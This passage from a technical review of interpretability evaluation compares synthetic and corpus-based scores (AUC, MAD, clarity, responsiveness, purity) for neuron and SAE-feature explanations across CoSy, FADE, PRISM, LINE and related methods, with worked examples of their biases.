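| AUPRC | 95.6% | 100% | 99.5% | 100% |

AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve, summarises how precision and recall trade off as the threshold for counting a concept as present changes.

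The AUC and MAD results vary by setting, which the averages don't show. CoSy's AUC fell for every unit in the two bird settings, but for only 21% to 50% of units in the other six. Oikarinen and colleagues attribute the difference to how common the concepts are. Each bird property appears in at least 5% of the photographs, whereas an ImageNet class makes up only 0.1% of the images.

The pets example shows why this matters. Suppose that deleting half of the pet labels happens to leave only the dogs. The test then compares the 50 dogs with the other 950 photographs, of which 50 show cats and activate the unit. The AUC is 1 − ½ × 50/950 = 0.974, compared with 1 for the full labels. In general, if a concept that matches the unit perfectly occurs in a share γ of the inputs, deleting half of its labels lowers the AUC by

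γ / (2(2 − γ))

This is 0.026 for pets. For a concept that occurs once in 1,000 inputs, it is 0.00025, well below the threshold of 0.001. Many SAE features are at least this rare.

CoSy normally lacks even this small signal. In the test, the controls are whatever the labels leave out, so changing the labels changes the controls. CoSy uses the same controls for every explanation, which is why "dog" and "pet" both scored exactly 0.95.

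Deleting labels at random leaves the mean activation of the remaining concept inputs about the same, so MAD is roughly as likely to rise as to fall. It fell for 45% to 50% of units in the six settings without birds. Oikarinen and colleagues' MAD omits CoSy's division by the controls' standard deviation, but with fixed controls that divisor is the same for every explanation of a unit, so dividing by it cannot help distinguish "dog" from "pet".

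The missing labels test deletes a random half of a concept's labels, but a real explanation that is too narrow can leave out a whole subcategory, as "dog" leaves out all the cats when a neuron responds to both. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore repeated the test on 400 output neurons for broader ImageNet categories, keeping only the largest real subcategory of each. CoSy's AUC fell for 54% of the neurons, compared with 52% for random deletion, and correlation fell for all of them in both versions. Random deletion seems to be a good enough imitation of real omissions.

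The tests set a low standard, as Oikarinen and colleagues acknowledge. AUPRC passes on average, but it fell for only 84% of the output neurons in the places network. Correlation passes only if the inputs are a random sample. When half of the inputs were those that activated the unit most strongly, a common way to save money, correlation fell for only 60% of units in the extra labels test.

All eight settings use natural inputs with labels from a dataset or from the text itself, so generated inputs did not cause these failures. Even if synthetic images of dogs were indistinguishable from real photographs, "dog" would still get an AUC of 0.95 for the pet unit. A better generator would not fix this, because the problem is what the score measures. The test results are therefore not evidence that synthetic inputs differ from natural ones.

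### Why prompts give incomplete labels

Oikarinen and colleagues explain why calculating correlation and IoU on synthetic inputs doesn't work, even if both metrics pass. In a synthetic evaluation, only inputs generated from the explanation count as containing the concept. Some of the controls contain it anyway, so the labels are incomplete by construction, much like the damaged labels in the missing labels test.

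In the pets example, suppose a researcher adds 50 synthetic pets to the 1,000 photographs and calculates IoU using the prompts as labels. The unit activates on 150 inputs, but only the 50 synthetic ones count as pets, so the correct explanation gets an IoU of 50/150 = 0.33. With 500 synthetic pets, it would get 500/600 = 0.83. The score therefore depends on how many pictures the researcher generated. The narrower explanation "dog" would get the same scores.

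The AUC of "pet" is 0.95 whether there are 50 pictures or 500. Oikarinen and colleagues accept AUC and MAD as sensible choices for labels of this kind, because missing labels hardly affect them. But for the same reason, AUC and MAD don't penalise an explanation that is too narrow, so Oikarinen and colleagues advise against relying only on these two metrics.

Penalising narrow explanations requires identifying which natural inputs contain the concept, at least among those that activate the unit. A person or a model can label these inputs, and the resulting recall can be combined with precision measured on synthetic inputs. *FADE* instead reports a separate score, purity, which measures whether the strongest activations occur on text that fits the explanation.

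### Units that respond to several unrelated concepts

Overly narrow explanations are a particular risk for units that respond to several unrelated concepts. Oikarinen and colleagues treat such a unit as activating when at least one of several concepts is present, so an explanation that names only one of them is too narrow.

Suppose the neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text has an activation of 1 on all four and 0 elsewhere, and that each makes up a separate 1% of a corpus. Then f is 0.04. The explanation "Korean text" has a precision of 1 and an AUC of ½ + 0.96/2 = 0.98, although its recall is only 0.25. The complete explanation, which names all four concepts, has the same AUC. If the neuron did not activate on some HTTP requests, the complete explanation would score lower than "Korean text".

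An explanation can therefore have a near-perfect AUC even if it leaves out three quarters of what activates the neuron. The score also does not show that the neuron has a single meaning.

CoSy's published comparison of methods could not have rewarded a complete explanation of such a unit. INVERT can join concepts with AND, OR and NOT, but Kopf and colleagues limited it to one concept per neuron.

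*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) gives each unit several descriptions. Its method, PRISM, collects 1,000 text excerpts from the top 1% of a unit's activations, sorts them into five clusters by meaning and has a language model describe each cluster. Earlier work had labelled one neuron in GPT-2 XL "possibly monosemantic" (it may have a single meaning), but PRISM's descriptions of it include quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles.

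PRISM's evaluation adapts CoSy to text and scores each of a neuron's five descriptions separately. For neurons in GPT-2 XL, the best description has an average AUC of 0.85, while the average over all five is 0.65. GPT-Explain, an earlier method that writes one description per neuron, gets 0.64.

PRISM's best description scores higher partly because it is chosen from five. When the descriptions came from other, randomly chosen neurons, the best of five still averaged 0.65, while all five averaged 0.52. PRISM's best descriptions scored 0.85, well above this baseline, so many neurons have at least one description that fits them. But GPT-Explain had only one attempt per neuron, and its score of 0.64 is about the same as the average for PRISM's descriptions.

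Neither figure measures whether the five descriptions together cover what activates the neuron. The best score reflects only one description. Dropping the lowest-scoring description raises the average, even if that description is true and accounts for a quarter of the activations.

*NeuronScope* (2026), which also explains neurons with several meanings, instead applies the simulation test to held-out natural text, correlating a model's predicted activations with the actual ones. In the example with four concepts, a perfect predictor given only "Korean text" would predict zero for the citations, dialogue and HTTP requests, and the correlation would be 0.49, compared with 1 for the complete explanation. In practice, the score also depends on how well the model predicts activations, so poor predictions can lower the correlation even when the explanation is good.

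Some recent work on images reports both kinds of score. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) reports mean activation and AUC on generated images, as well as a correlation with predicted activations. Zaigrajew and colleagues do much the same. In the places networks, LINE beat Describe-and-Dissect on synthetic scores but not on correlation. If that reversal is real, labels that are too narrow could explain it.

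## Synthetic text compared with corpus text in language models

*FADE* scores the same explanation on text generated by a language model and on text from a corpus. In every comparison it reports, the synthetic score is lower on average, whereas the example of close-up mug pictures would lead us to expect a higher one. Much of this gap may be unrelated to distribution shift, because the two scores also use different methods to find concept inputs and compare those inputs with different things.

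### Clarity, responsiveness and purity

The method gives each explanation three scores for the inputs that activate a unit, plus a fourth for the unit's effect on the model's output. The three input scores are:

- **Clarity:** the evaluator model writes texts that fit the explanation. The score measures how well the unit's activations separate these texts from ordinary corpus sentences.
- **Responsiveness:** the evaluator model rates corpus sentences as 0 (concept absent), 1 (partly expressed) or 2 (clearly present). After discarding the 1s, the score measures how well the activations separate the 2s from the 0s.
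- **Purity:** this score uses the same ratings, and measures whether the strongest activations fall on the 2s.

Clarity and responsiveness are both absolute Gini coefficients, calculated as |2 × AUC − 1|. An AUC of 0.5 becomes 0, and an AUC of 0.785 becomes 0.57. Because of the absolute value, neurons that represent a concept by activating less when it is present can also score highly.

It also means that useless explanations of neurons don't score zero on average. The random explanations that Kopf and colleagues tried on ResNet18 had AUCs with a standard deviation of 0.21, so they would average about 0.34 on this scale. If neurons in language models vary as much, their scores are inflated relative to those of SAE features, for which a random explanation mostly produces ties at zero and a score near 0.

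The published formula in *FADE*, like CoSy's, counts only strict wins and gives no credit for ties. A feature that stayed at zero on almost every text would therefore have an AUC near 0 and a clarity near 1. *FADE* reports many SAE features with low clarity, so its software presumably counts each tie as half a win.

Purity is the average precision of the rated sentences, sorted from the strongest activation to the weakest. It is the mean, over the sentences that contain the concept, of the share of sentences up to and including each one that contain it. If the order is concept, other, concept, other, purity is (1/1 + 2/3)/2 = 0.83. Despite the name "average precision", these shares correspond to what Oikarinen and colleagues call recall.

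### The gap between the scores

The main experiments cover 1,000 random units at a time from one layer of a model. One of the models is Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model from Google. Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for this model, includes one with about 16,000 features and one with about 65,000 for the same layer. The corpus is a held-out part of the Pile, split into 5.4 million sentences, all of which serve as controls when measuring clarity. The evaluator model, GPT-4o mini, receives 15 requests for synthetic texts per explanation.

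Some of the explanations come from Neuronpedia, a public website with explanations for many SAEs. The others come from MaxAct\*, *FADE*'s own procedure, in which a language model reads 15 sentences drawn from the 1,000 that activate the unit most.

| Units in layer 20 | Explanations | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | MaxAct\* | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| 16K SAE features | MaxAct\* | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
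| 16K SAE features | Neuronpedia | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| 65K SAE features | MaxAct\* | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| 65K SAE features | Neuronpedia | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.56 |

Responsiveness exceeds clarity by 0.07 for neurons and by 0.21 to 0.35 for SAE features. With 1,000 units per row, the gaps for SAE features are too large to be due to chance. With MaxAct\*, explanations of neurons score higher than those of 16K features on clarity but lower on responsiveness and purity.

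The corpus score has a bias that would produce a gap between synthetic and corpus scores even with a perfect generator. The gap alone is therefore not enough to show an effect of distribution shift, in which GPT-4o mini writes unnatural text that fails to activate features that work well on real text.

### How choosing sentences by activation raises the corpus score

To find examples of rare concepts, *FADE* samples 500 sentences. It takes 50 from those that activate the unit most and divides the other 450 equally among four bands of activation: the bottom 50% of sentences, the next 25%, the next 20% and the top 5%. This finds more sentences that contain the concept, but mostly ones that activate the unit.

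In a hypothetical corpus of a million sentences, 1,000 contain a concept, and an SAE feature activates on 500 of those and on nothing else. Its AUC on natural text is 0.5 + 0.5/2 = 0.75, which is equivalent to a Gini coefficient of 0.5. A generator that imitated natural text perfectly would also give a clarity of 0.5.

The responsiveness of the same feature would be almost 1. All 50 of the strongest sentences contain the concept. The other 450 would add, on average, about one more sentence that activates the feature and only 0.2 sentences that contain the concept without activating it. The feature would therefore be active on more than 99% of the concept sentences shown to the evaluator model, and the gap between the scores would be 0.5 even without any shift.

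The bias is smaller for units whose strongest activations occur on many kinds of text. Suppose a neuron's activations are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and are higher by 1 on average when the concept is present. In the same corpus, only about two of the 50 sentences that activate it most would contain the concept. The natural Gini coefficient would be 0.52 and the responsiveness about 0.7, a gap of roughly 0.2. Selection by activation could therefore explain why SAE features have a larger gap than neurons.

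Discarding the ratings of partly expressed concepts probably raises responsiveness further. When GPT-4o rated about 288,000 sentences for SAE features, it found the concept clearly present in 19,716 and partly expressed in 24,766. Responsiveness therefore excludes more than half of the sentences that expressed the concept at all, probably those on which a unit responds least reliably.

The corpus score can also be lower because almost a third of the rated sentences come from the 5% that activate the unit most. Sentences that activate the unit for an unrelated reason are therefore much more common in this sample than among the control sentences used to measure clarity. This mainly lowers the scores of explanations that name only one of a unit's several meanings.

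Rating errors can also lower it. GPT-4o mini agreed with GPT-4o on 93% of the sentences that GPT-4o had rated 0. The remaining 7% amount to about 16,000 sentences, nearly as many as GPT-4o had rated 2. GPT-4o mini probably rated many of them 1, and the method discards those, but any it rated 2 would mix unrelated text into the concept group.

A cleaner measure of shift would use the same controls for both scores and choose corpus sentences without looking at the unit's activations.

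### An explanation that works as a label but not as a prompt

One SAE feature activates on the expression "under someone's belt", as in having three titles under one's belt. Its explanation is "belt". *FADE* reports low clarity for this explanation but high responsiveness and purity.

The label "belt" works for existing text because the feature activates most strongly on sentences that contain the word, which the evaluator model classifies as matches. But a generator prompted with "belt" is likely to write about leather belts, seat belts and conveyor belts, which don't activate the feature.

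The low clarity score is right to mark the explanation as too broad, because the corpus contains leather belts too. If one in five natural sentences about a "belt" uses the idiom, compared with one in 20 generated ones, and the feature activates only on the idiom, the Gini coefficient would be 0.2 on natural text and 0.05 on generated text. Clarity would then be 0.15 too low because the generator writes about literal belts too often, but a responsiveness near 1 would be about 0.8 too high.

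A feature with the explanation "Frequent presence of token 'self' indicating object oriented programming concept" provides more direct evidence. Its clarity, which is measured on synthetic text, is low, while its responsiveness is 0.93 and its purity is 0.81. Some occurrences of "self" in the corpus sentences that *FADE* shows for this feature don't activate it. In this case, natural text supports the low clarity score, and the high responsiveness overstates how reliably "self" activates the feature.

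The same mechanism would explain why clarity is lower for the larger SAE. Larger SAEs tend to divide concepts more finely, so an explanation of the same quality is more likely to omit a condition for the feature to activate. Going from 16K to 65K features lowers clarity more than responsiveness, by 0.11 compared with 0.07 for MaxAct\* explanations and by 0.14 compared with 0.03 for Neuronpedia's.

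Explanations can also fail by being too narrow, and this bias occurs in a real model. One explanation of a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, lists names such as "Bryson" and "Brianna". It scores well on clarity and responsiveness, but its purity is close to zero because the neuron also responds to the word "is" in some contexts and to certain patterns in code. MaxAct\* instead explains the neuron as responding to the word "is". This explanation has lower clarity and responsiveness but higher purity.

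### Text that names its own concept

Generated text can also make an explanation look better than it is, if the text states the concept more openly than natural text does. For example, a language model asked for irony may write "How ironic that the fire station burned down", though people who are being ironic seldom say that they are.

A unit that only detects the word "ironic" could pass as an irony detector on generated texts. If 90% of the generated ironic texts contain the word and only 5% of natural ironic sentences do, the unit would have a Gini coefficient of about 0.9 on the generated texts and 0.05 on the natural ones. The generated texts would also be easy for an evaluator model to label, so its high accuracy on them would be weak evidence that it can recognise irony in a corpus.

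How synthetic text compares with corpus text depends heavily on the instructions to the generator. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tell Gemini to include words from the explanation, which suits a feature that responds to particular words. *FADE*'s prompt says the concept need not be explicit and asks for variety in style, tone, context and length. One of its sample texts contains deliberate typing errors. This prompt is fairer for an abstract concept, but may miss a feature that responds only when the word is present.

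Neither instruction ensures that the generated texts express the concept as openly or subtly as corpus texts do. Counting how many texts of each kind contain a word from the explanation would reveal a large difference. Similar counts would not prove that the texts are equivalent, since a text can make its subject obvious without naming it.

### Pass rates and human ratings

Gur-Arieh and colleagues' ten-sentence test has no corpus half, but it shows how much a synthetic result can depend on the wording of an explanation. They compare several ways of writing one:

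- **MaxAct** gives a language model the inputs that activate the feature most.
- **VocabProj** gives it the words that the feature's direction promotes or suppresses in the output.
- **TokenChange** gives it the words whose scores change most when the feature is amplified.
- **Ensemble Raw** gives it the evidence from all three methods at once.
- **Ensemble Concat** joins the three finished explanations into one text.

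The percentages of explanations that passed are listed below. An MLP is one of the two main kinds of layer in these models, and the residual stream is the running total that every layer adds its output to.

| Units | MaxAct | VocabProj | Ensemble Raw | Ensemble Concat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, MLP neurons | 86 | 71 | 86 | 85 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, MLP SAE features | 56 | 20 | 63 | 39 |
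| GPT-2 small, residual SAE features | 44 | 24 | 60 | 42 |
| GPT-2 small, MLP SAE features | 40 | 6 | 50 | 24 |

The neurons' high pass rates are less impressive than they look, since even useless explanations of neurons pass about half the time.

Ensemble Concat contains the complete MaxAct explanation, yet for Llama's SAE features it passes only 39% of the time, compared with 56% for MaxAct alone. This is probably because Gemini bases some of its five sentences on the words the feature promotes, which may not activate it. The lower score is fair if the whole text is taken as a claim about which inputs activate the feature, but it doesn't make the MaxAct part less true.

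The result also suggests that longer explanations do not always score higher. Ensemble Concat and Ensemble Raw use the same evidence, but the joined text from Ensemble Concat passes 18 to 26 percentage points less often for the three groups of SAE features. Extra words seem to help only if they describe what activates the feature.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared these results with human judgement by asking six graduate students to rate explanations of 100 random SAE features from Gemma-2 2B. The students preferred MaxAct to VocabProj, and Ensemble Raw to both, for describing the inputs that activate a feature. The synthetic test gives the same order.

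This agreement is encouraging but limited. With only three methods, a random ranking would match one time in six. The students also judged the explanations against the same data that the MaxAct explanations came from, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that this may have favoured MaxAct. A fairer comparison would have tested the explanations on activating sentences that no method had used to generate them.

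### Inputs that a corpus misses

A corpus can also contain nothing that activates a unit. Researchers call an SAE feature dead if it never activates on their sample. According to Gur-Arieh and colleagues, up to 29% of the features in some of Gemma-2's SAEs appear dead.

Some of the features that look dead may just be rare. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe Neuronpedia's sample as 25,000 passages of 128 tokens, or 3.2 million tokens. A feature that activates on one token in ten million would activate 0.32 times on average in a sample this size. If its activations are independent, it has a 73% chance (e^−0.32) of never activating in the sample.

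Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried to activate 1,850 features of Gemma-2 2B that Neuronpedia lists as dead. For each feature, they had Gemini write 150 sentences from explanations based on the feature's effect on the output, which require no activating examples. They also assembled 1,450 sequences from the words most associated with the feature's output. They counted a feature as revived if any of these prompts activated it.

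The prompts revived 491 residual-stream features (62%) and 85 MLP features (9%). One revived feature, which had not activated on the corpus, promotes words about games and players. It activated on a constructed line about "Player Agency" and "branching narratives", which could easily appear in a real document about game design.

Most of the revivals are harder to interpret. Gemini's sentences activated only 12% of the revived features, while 73% responded to a prompt containing only the beginning-of-text marker and a single token. Activation on such a short prompt may depend as much on the token's position at the start as on its meaning. With 1,600 attempts per feature, some successes may also be accidental. Gur-Arieh and colleagues do not report trying one feature's prompts on other dead features, a control that would have shown how much the explanations helped.

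The experiment shows that many of these features can activate, but it is weaker evidence about what they respond to in ordinary use. A single activation in 1,600 attempts would not produce a good synthetic score. Still, a lack of activations in a corpus doesn't show that an explanation is wrong, especially if the corpus contains few examples of the concept.

The way researchers clean a corpus can create the same problem for common inputs. *FADE* splits the Pile into sentences, which removes line breaks. One feature in the 65K SAE responds to line breaks, but MaxAct\* produced the explanation "Mathematical expressions and significant numerical values" because the cleaned corpus contained only sentences unrelated to the feature. Even with the correct explanation, the evaluator model would have found no line breaks to rate, whereas a generator could produce them on request.

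### Whether synthetic and corpus measures rank methods alike

The measures mostly agree when one method's explanations are better overall than another's. *FADE* had six language models of different sizes write explanations for the same SAE. Clarity and responsiveness agree on the better model in 13 of the 15 possible pairs, with one tie and one disagreement. GPT-4o is best on clarity, responsiveness and purity, and the smallest Llama model is worst on all three.

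The three measures' rankings agree less when the methods write different kinds of explanation. Among four such methods, MaxAct\* ranks first on all three measures, but TF-IDF, which lists words that are unusually frequent in the activating sentences, ranks third on clarity, second on responsiveness and last on purity.

*Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger disagreement. The paper proposes writing explanations in a small formal language. For example, `[:symbol color:]` matches the exact string "color", while `[:field color:]` matches any word for a colour, such as "red". It compares this approach with two methods that use ordinary language, on 100 features per layer in three sets of SAEs. Token-act-pair shows a language model five activating examples with a number beside each token, and max-acts shows it 20 examples with the activating tokens marked. Each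 cell below gives the averages for GPT-2 small, Gemma's 16K features and Gemma's 65K features, in that order.

| Explanations | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| token-act-pair | 0.45, 0.34, 0.25 | 0.81, 0.76, 0.75 | 0.71, 0.69, 0.69 |
| max-acts | 0.70, 0.59, 0.45 | 0.87, 0.82, 0.79 | 0.78, 0.77, 0.75 |
| semantic regexes | 0.68, 0.57, 0.47 | 0.83, 0.76, 0.76 | 0.66, 0.58, 0.59 |

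Semantic regexes score about as well as max-acts on clarity and well above token-act-pair, which supports Boggust and colleagues' conclusion that semantic regexes are as accurate as ordinary language. But their purity scores are the lowest in all three sets, and 0.12 to 0.19 below those of max-acts, a substantial difference over so many features.

One possible reason is that semantic regexes are often too narrow. Boggust and colleagues note that the language doesn't specify whether `[:symbol fruit:]` also matches "Fruit". If the feature responds to both, a generator that writes "fruit" would still produce activating text, so clarity would be unaffected. But an evaluator model that applies the expression strictly would reject corpus sentences with "Fruit", and purity would fall. The evaluator model may also misinterpret the notation, which is explained to it only through a short description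 and a few examples.

The results also give little evidence that explanation length drives synthetic scores. The median semantic regex has 41 characters, compared with 55 for token-act-pair and 139 for max-acts. Semantic regexes have about the same clarity as max-acts explanations and much higher clarity than token-act-pair explanations.

The choice of language model can also affect the comparison. When GPT-4o replaced GPT-4o mini as both explanation writer and evaluator, the order of the methods on clarity stayed the same, but semantic regexes' lead over token-act-pair shrank from 0.24 to 0.09. Because both roles changed at once, it is unclear whether GPT-4o wrote better explanations or better test sentences.

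Boggust and colleagues also had 24 AI specialists write test phrases for 12 features in place of the generator. Given `[:field days of the week:]`, many participants wrote a single word such as "Monday", which activated the feature only slightly. The ordinary-language explanation "days of the week indicating specific events" named the same days but led participants to write longer phrases, which supplied the necessary context and activated the feature more. People can therefore misjudge what kind of text activates a feature, just as language models do.

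Clarity and purity also give conflicting results in *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025). The paper studies transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but imitate a layer's calculation instead of reconstructing its activations. Its method, WeightLens, uses a transcoder's weights to predict which tokens should activate a feature. It then gives the model each token on its own and keeps those that activate the feature.

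On about 250 features per layer of Gemma-2-2B, WeightLens generally scores higher than Neuronpedia and MaxAct\* on clarity and responsiveness, but lower on purity. The clarity result is not surprising, because WeightLens checks that the tokens it selects activate a feature without context, and those tokens will probably also activate it in generated sentences. A feature that needs context may get no explanation. Only 33% of the Gemma features had at least one token that passed the check.

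One of these features activates on the word "receptor" and on Python code for drawing graphs. "Receptor" activates it in isolation but "plots" does not, so Golimblevskaia and colleagues acknowledge that WeightLens explains the feature only partly. Generated sentences about receptors should give the explanation a high clarity score, but the graph-drawing code in the corpus would lower its purity score.

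## When a successful validation misleads

CoSy passed its developers' checks. Correct class names scored far above random ones, and output neurons responded about equally to generated and natural pictures. Such checks support a score only in cases like the ones they covered, and explanations of hidden units often differ from those cases in ways that repeating the checks would not reveal.

### From output neurons to hidden units

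Kopf and colleagues could check CoSy only on output neurons, because nobody knows the correct explanation of a hidden unit. They then used it to compare explanation methods on hidden layers, where researchers need explanations most. This assumes that hidden units respond to generated images as output neurons do, and that the generator depicts the labels of hidden units as well as it depicts class names.

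The benchmark covers 50 random neurons near the end of each of six networks. Each cell gives the average AUC, then the average MAD:

| Network | Training data | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | ImageNet | 0.61, 0.69 | 0.93, 3.85 | 0.93, 3.23 |
| ResNet50 | ImageNet | 0.44, −0.08 | 0.95, 4.98 | 0.96, 4.62 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 0.53, 0.12 | 0.78, 1.29 | 0.89, 1.67 |
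| DINO ViT-S/8 | ImageNet | 0.59, 0.37 | 0.95, 4.59 | 0.73, 2.70 |
| DenseNet161 | Places365 | 0.56, 0.44 | 0.82, 2.52 | 0.85, 2.21 |
| ResNet50 | Places365 | 0.65, 1.11 | 0.92, 3.73 | 0.94, 3.54 |

The assumption about the generator is doubtful for MILAN because, as Kopf and colleagues acknowledge, its vague phrases are harder to turn into images than class names. A low score is therefore weaker evidence against a MILAN explanation than against a class name.

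INVERT and CLIP-Dissect are closer to the tested case because they choose from lists of ordinary words and class names. Kopf and colleagues added the class names of each dataset to CLIP-Dissect's list of 20,000 common English words. Zaigrajew and colleagues report that additions like this raised the scores of both methods. Without the extra names, CLIP-Dissect averaged 0.89 and INVERT 0.84 on the ResNet50 for places, compared with 0.92 and 0.94 in the table. Class names may suit these networks better, but they are the only kind of label on which CoSy has passed its checks.

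The assumption about hidden units is harder to defend because they are much less selective. In ViT-B/16, output neurons labeled with their correct class names have an average MAD of 13.1, while the best method in the table reaches 1.67 on hidden neurons. Poor labels could explain part of the difference, but LINE, which searches for labels that activate a neuron strongly, reaches only 2.12 on hidden neurons in the same network.

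The AUC of a less selective unit is more sensitive to shift. With normally distributed activations, a MAD of 1.67 corresponds to an AUC of 0.88. If half a standard deviation of that MAD comes from using generated pictures, the AUC on natural images is 0.80. The same shift in an output neuron with a MAD of 13 leaves the AUC at 1.00. CoSy's checks used output neurons, the units whose AUC is least sensitive to shift.

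MILAN's low scores are somewhat reassuring about hidden units because they serve as an unplanned repeat of the random-explanation check. MILAN's labels average 0.56 over the six networks, so any general preference for generated pictures must be small in these layers. But the standard deviation between neurons is about 0.2, so individual neurons could still have a strong preference.

In earlier layers, which are further from the tested case, Kopf and colleagues also scored FALCON, which matches captions to crops of strongly activating images. FALCON normally explains only neurons that meet two thresholds, and fewer than 50 qualified. To use a random sample, they set both thresholds to zero, and FALCON's AUC was about 0.5. This result is partly due to neurons that FALCON would normally have excluded.

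LINE's AUC stays above 0.8 in the earliest layers that Zaigrajew and colleagues tested, although LINE starts from ImageNet class names and early units mostly respond to colours and textures. They credit its repeated search for better labels. The search may have found labels for the textures themselves, or names of objects whose pictures always contain those textures. The AUC would be high in both cases, but only the texture labels would be correct explanations.

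Hidden units can be tested more directly when the labels come with photographs. INVERT takes its labels from a labelled dataset, so researchers could calculate the AUC for the same label and hidden neuron on generated pictures and then on natural ones. LINE already records activations on both kinds of picture for some labels, but uses those from natural pictures only to choose where to start.

### Wrong explanations that are nearly right

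A random explanation for the "coffee mug" neuron might be "submarine". Explanation methods seldom make an error that large, because they have access to the neuron's activations, and are more likely to produce "teapot". A score that separates "coffee mug" from "submarine" may not separate it from "teapot".

Random explanations include very few of these near misses. If each ImageNet class has five close relatives among the other 999, a random wrong label is a close relative only 0.5% of the time. A check on 50 neurons would then contain 0.25 near misses on average.

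AUC is also poorly suited to detecting near misses for selective units. Suppose a neuron's activations have a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 6.5 on pugs, 4 on bulldogs and 0 on the controls. The label "pug" has an AUC above 0.999, "bulldog" has Φ(4/√2) = 0.998, and a random label has 0.5. The gap of 0.5 between "pug" and the random label would look reassuring, even though "pug" scores only about 0.002 higher than "bulldog".

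MAD separates these two labels easily. With 50 pictures of each breed, the difference of 2.5 has a standard error of 0.2. But the label with the highest MAD is not always correct, because pictures that fit a narrow label can activate a hidden unit more strongly than pictures that fit the complete explanation.

Different labels can have similar scores for the same neuron. Kopf and colleagues describe two neurons for which INVERT and CLIP-Dissect chose different but visually similar concepts, all with high scores. Zaigrajew and colleagues show a hidden neuron in ResNet18 with an AUC of 1.00 for "airliner", 0.99 for "aircraft" and 0.94 for "car". In ResNet50, another neuron has an AUC of 0.97 for each of "acorn squash", "squash" and "schnauzer". This neuron may really respond to both vegetables and dogs, but someone who saw only "squash" and its score would have no reason to suspect that it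 responds to dogs. Some related labels do have clearly different scores. For example, one ResNet18 neuron has an AUC of 1.00 for "stopwatch" and 0.88 for "clock".

Validation can still mislead when it uses edited natural photographs. Zaigrajew and colleagues took photographs that strongly activated a neuron and had an image editor remove the object named in the neuron's label. Removing a volcano or a steam train reduced the corresponding neuron's activation almost to zero. This is good evidence that the labels refer to the right part of the picture, but a neuron that responds to any mountain or any train would lose its activation too. Replacing the steam train with an electric one would test whether the neuron responds specifically to steam trains.

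The editing also introduced errors. The editor sometimes left the object in place or changed something else, and changes in image size sometimes appeared to lower activations artificially. Zaigrajew and colleagues therefore recommend checking the edited images by eye.

Random explanations are still a useful minimum test, because they reveal when a score is high for every explanation. Testing whether a score can distinguish between plausible explanations requires plausible wrong answers, such as other dog breeds for a "pug" neuron or other vehicles for an "airliner" neuron.

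### Averages that hide errors in single units

Synthetic and natural scores can have the same average, and even the same distribution, while disagreeing about most units. Suppose researchers accept an explanation if its AUC is at least 0.85, and that their 100 explanations fall into three groups:

| Explanations | Natural AUC | Synthetic AUC | Decision from the synthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|
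| 40 | 0.90 | 0.90 | correctly accept |
| 30 | 0.75 | 0.90 | wrongly accept |
| 30 | 0.90 | 0.75 | wrongly reject |

Both scores average 0.855 and have identical histograms, with 70 values of 0.90 and 30 of 0.75. Yet 60 of the 100 decisions are wrong, including every rejection. The correlation between the two scores is −0.43, so a low synthetic score is a sign of a good explanation here. Pairing the two scores for each unit would reveal the problem, for instance through the average absolute error, which is 0.09.

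The errors plausibly go in both directions, since unusually typical pictures raise some scores and misread labels lower others. If the errors are unrelated to the explanation method, they still cancel out when researchers compare methods over enough units.

LINE's results show that agreement between average scores may not hold for individual neurons. Besides CoSy's scores, AUC and MAD, Zaigrajew and colleagues report the correlation between activations on natural photographs and a separate model's ratings. LINE has the highest overall average on all three measures. Across the individual neurons it labelled, however, AUC and MAD are only weakly related to this correlation, so a researcher could not use them to pick out the labels that do best on natural photographs.

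The synthetic scores may still be right despite this. Most of LINE's AUCs are close to 1, which leaves little variation for another measure to match. The correlation also penalises narrow labels, unlike AUC and MAD.

### Methods that optimise the score

A benchmark is easier for a method that has already used the same formula or generator to search for explanations. INVERT searches with the AUC formula that CoSy uses for scoring. Kopf and colleagues, three of whom helped develop INVERT, warn that this overlap may favour INVERT.

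The benchmark is consistent with their warning. INVERT has a higher AUC than CLIP-Dissect on four of the six networks, but a lower MAD on five. Most of the AUC gaps are too small to be reliable with 50 neurons per network, so this is weak evidence of a bias. INVERT also doesn't use the generated pictures to produce its labels, so its high synthetic AUC does test whether those labels work on pictures from a different source.

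LINE has more in common with the benchmark, because it uses generated pictures during its search. For each neuron, it proceeds as follows:

1. It calculates the neuron's mean activation on 50 natural photographs of each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, then keeps the five best class names and five random ones.
2. Stable Diffusion XL draws five pictures for each of these names, and the mean activation on those pictures becomes the name's score.
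3. A language model, Llama 3.1 8B, reads the names with their scores and proposes a new label of one to three words.
4. Stable Diffusion XL draws five pictures for the new label, which receives a score in the same way.
5. After ten proposals, the language model writes one more label that summarises the three best, and LINE scores this too.
6. LINE returns the label with the highest score.

CoSy also uses Stable Diffusion XL. A search for the highest score tends to select labels whose generated pictures happen to activate the neuron strongly. Suppose ten labels all have a mean activation of 1.0 on natural photographs, but the way the generator draws each label shifts its mean by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.2. The highest of the ten is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's synthetic activation is about 1.3. Drawing 50 new pictures with the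 same generator would not correct this, because the error comes from how the generator draws the label, not from the particular pictures.

Zaigrajew and colleagues tested how much the shared generator matters by running LINE's search with a different one, FLUX.1, while CoSy kept Stable Diffusion XL. They also tried LINE without the language model's proposals, and a version that joins the three best labels with "AND". The averages over six networks, with 100 neurons in each, were:

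| Method | AUC | MAD | Correlation on natural photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LINE | 0.95 | 3.71 | 0.047 |
| LINE, search with FLUX.1 | 0.93 | 3.41 | 0.046 |
| LINE, starting names only | 0.90 | 3.01 | 0.045 |
| LINE, three labels joined | 0.96 | 3.86 | 0.072 |
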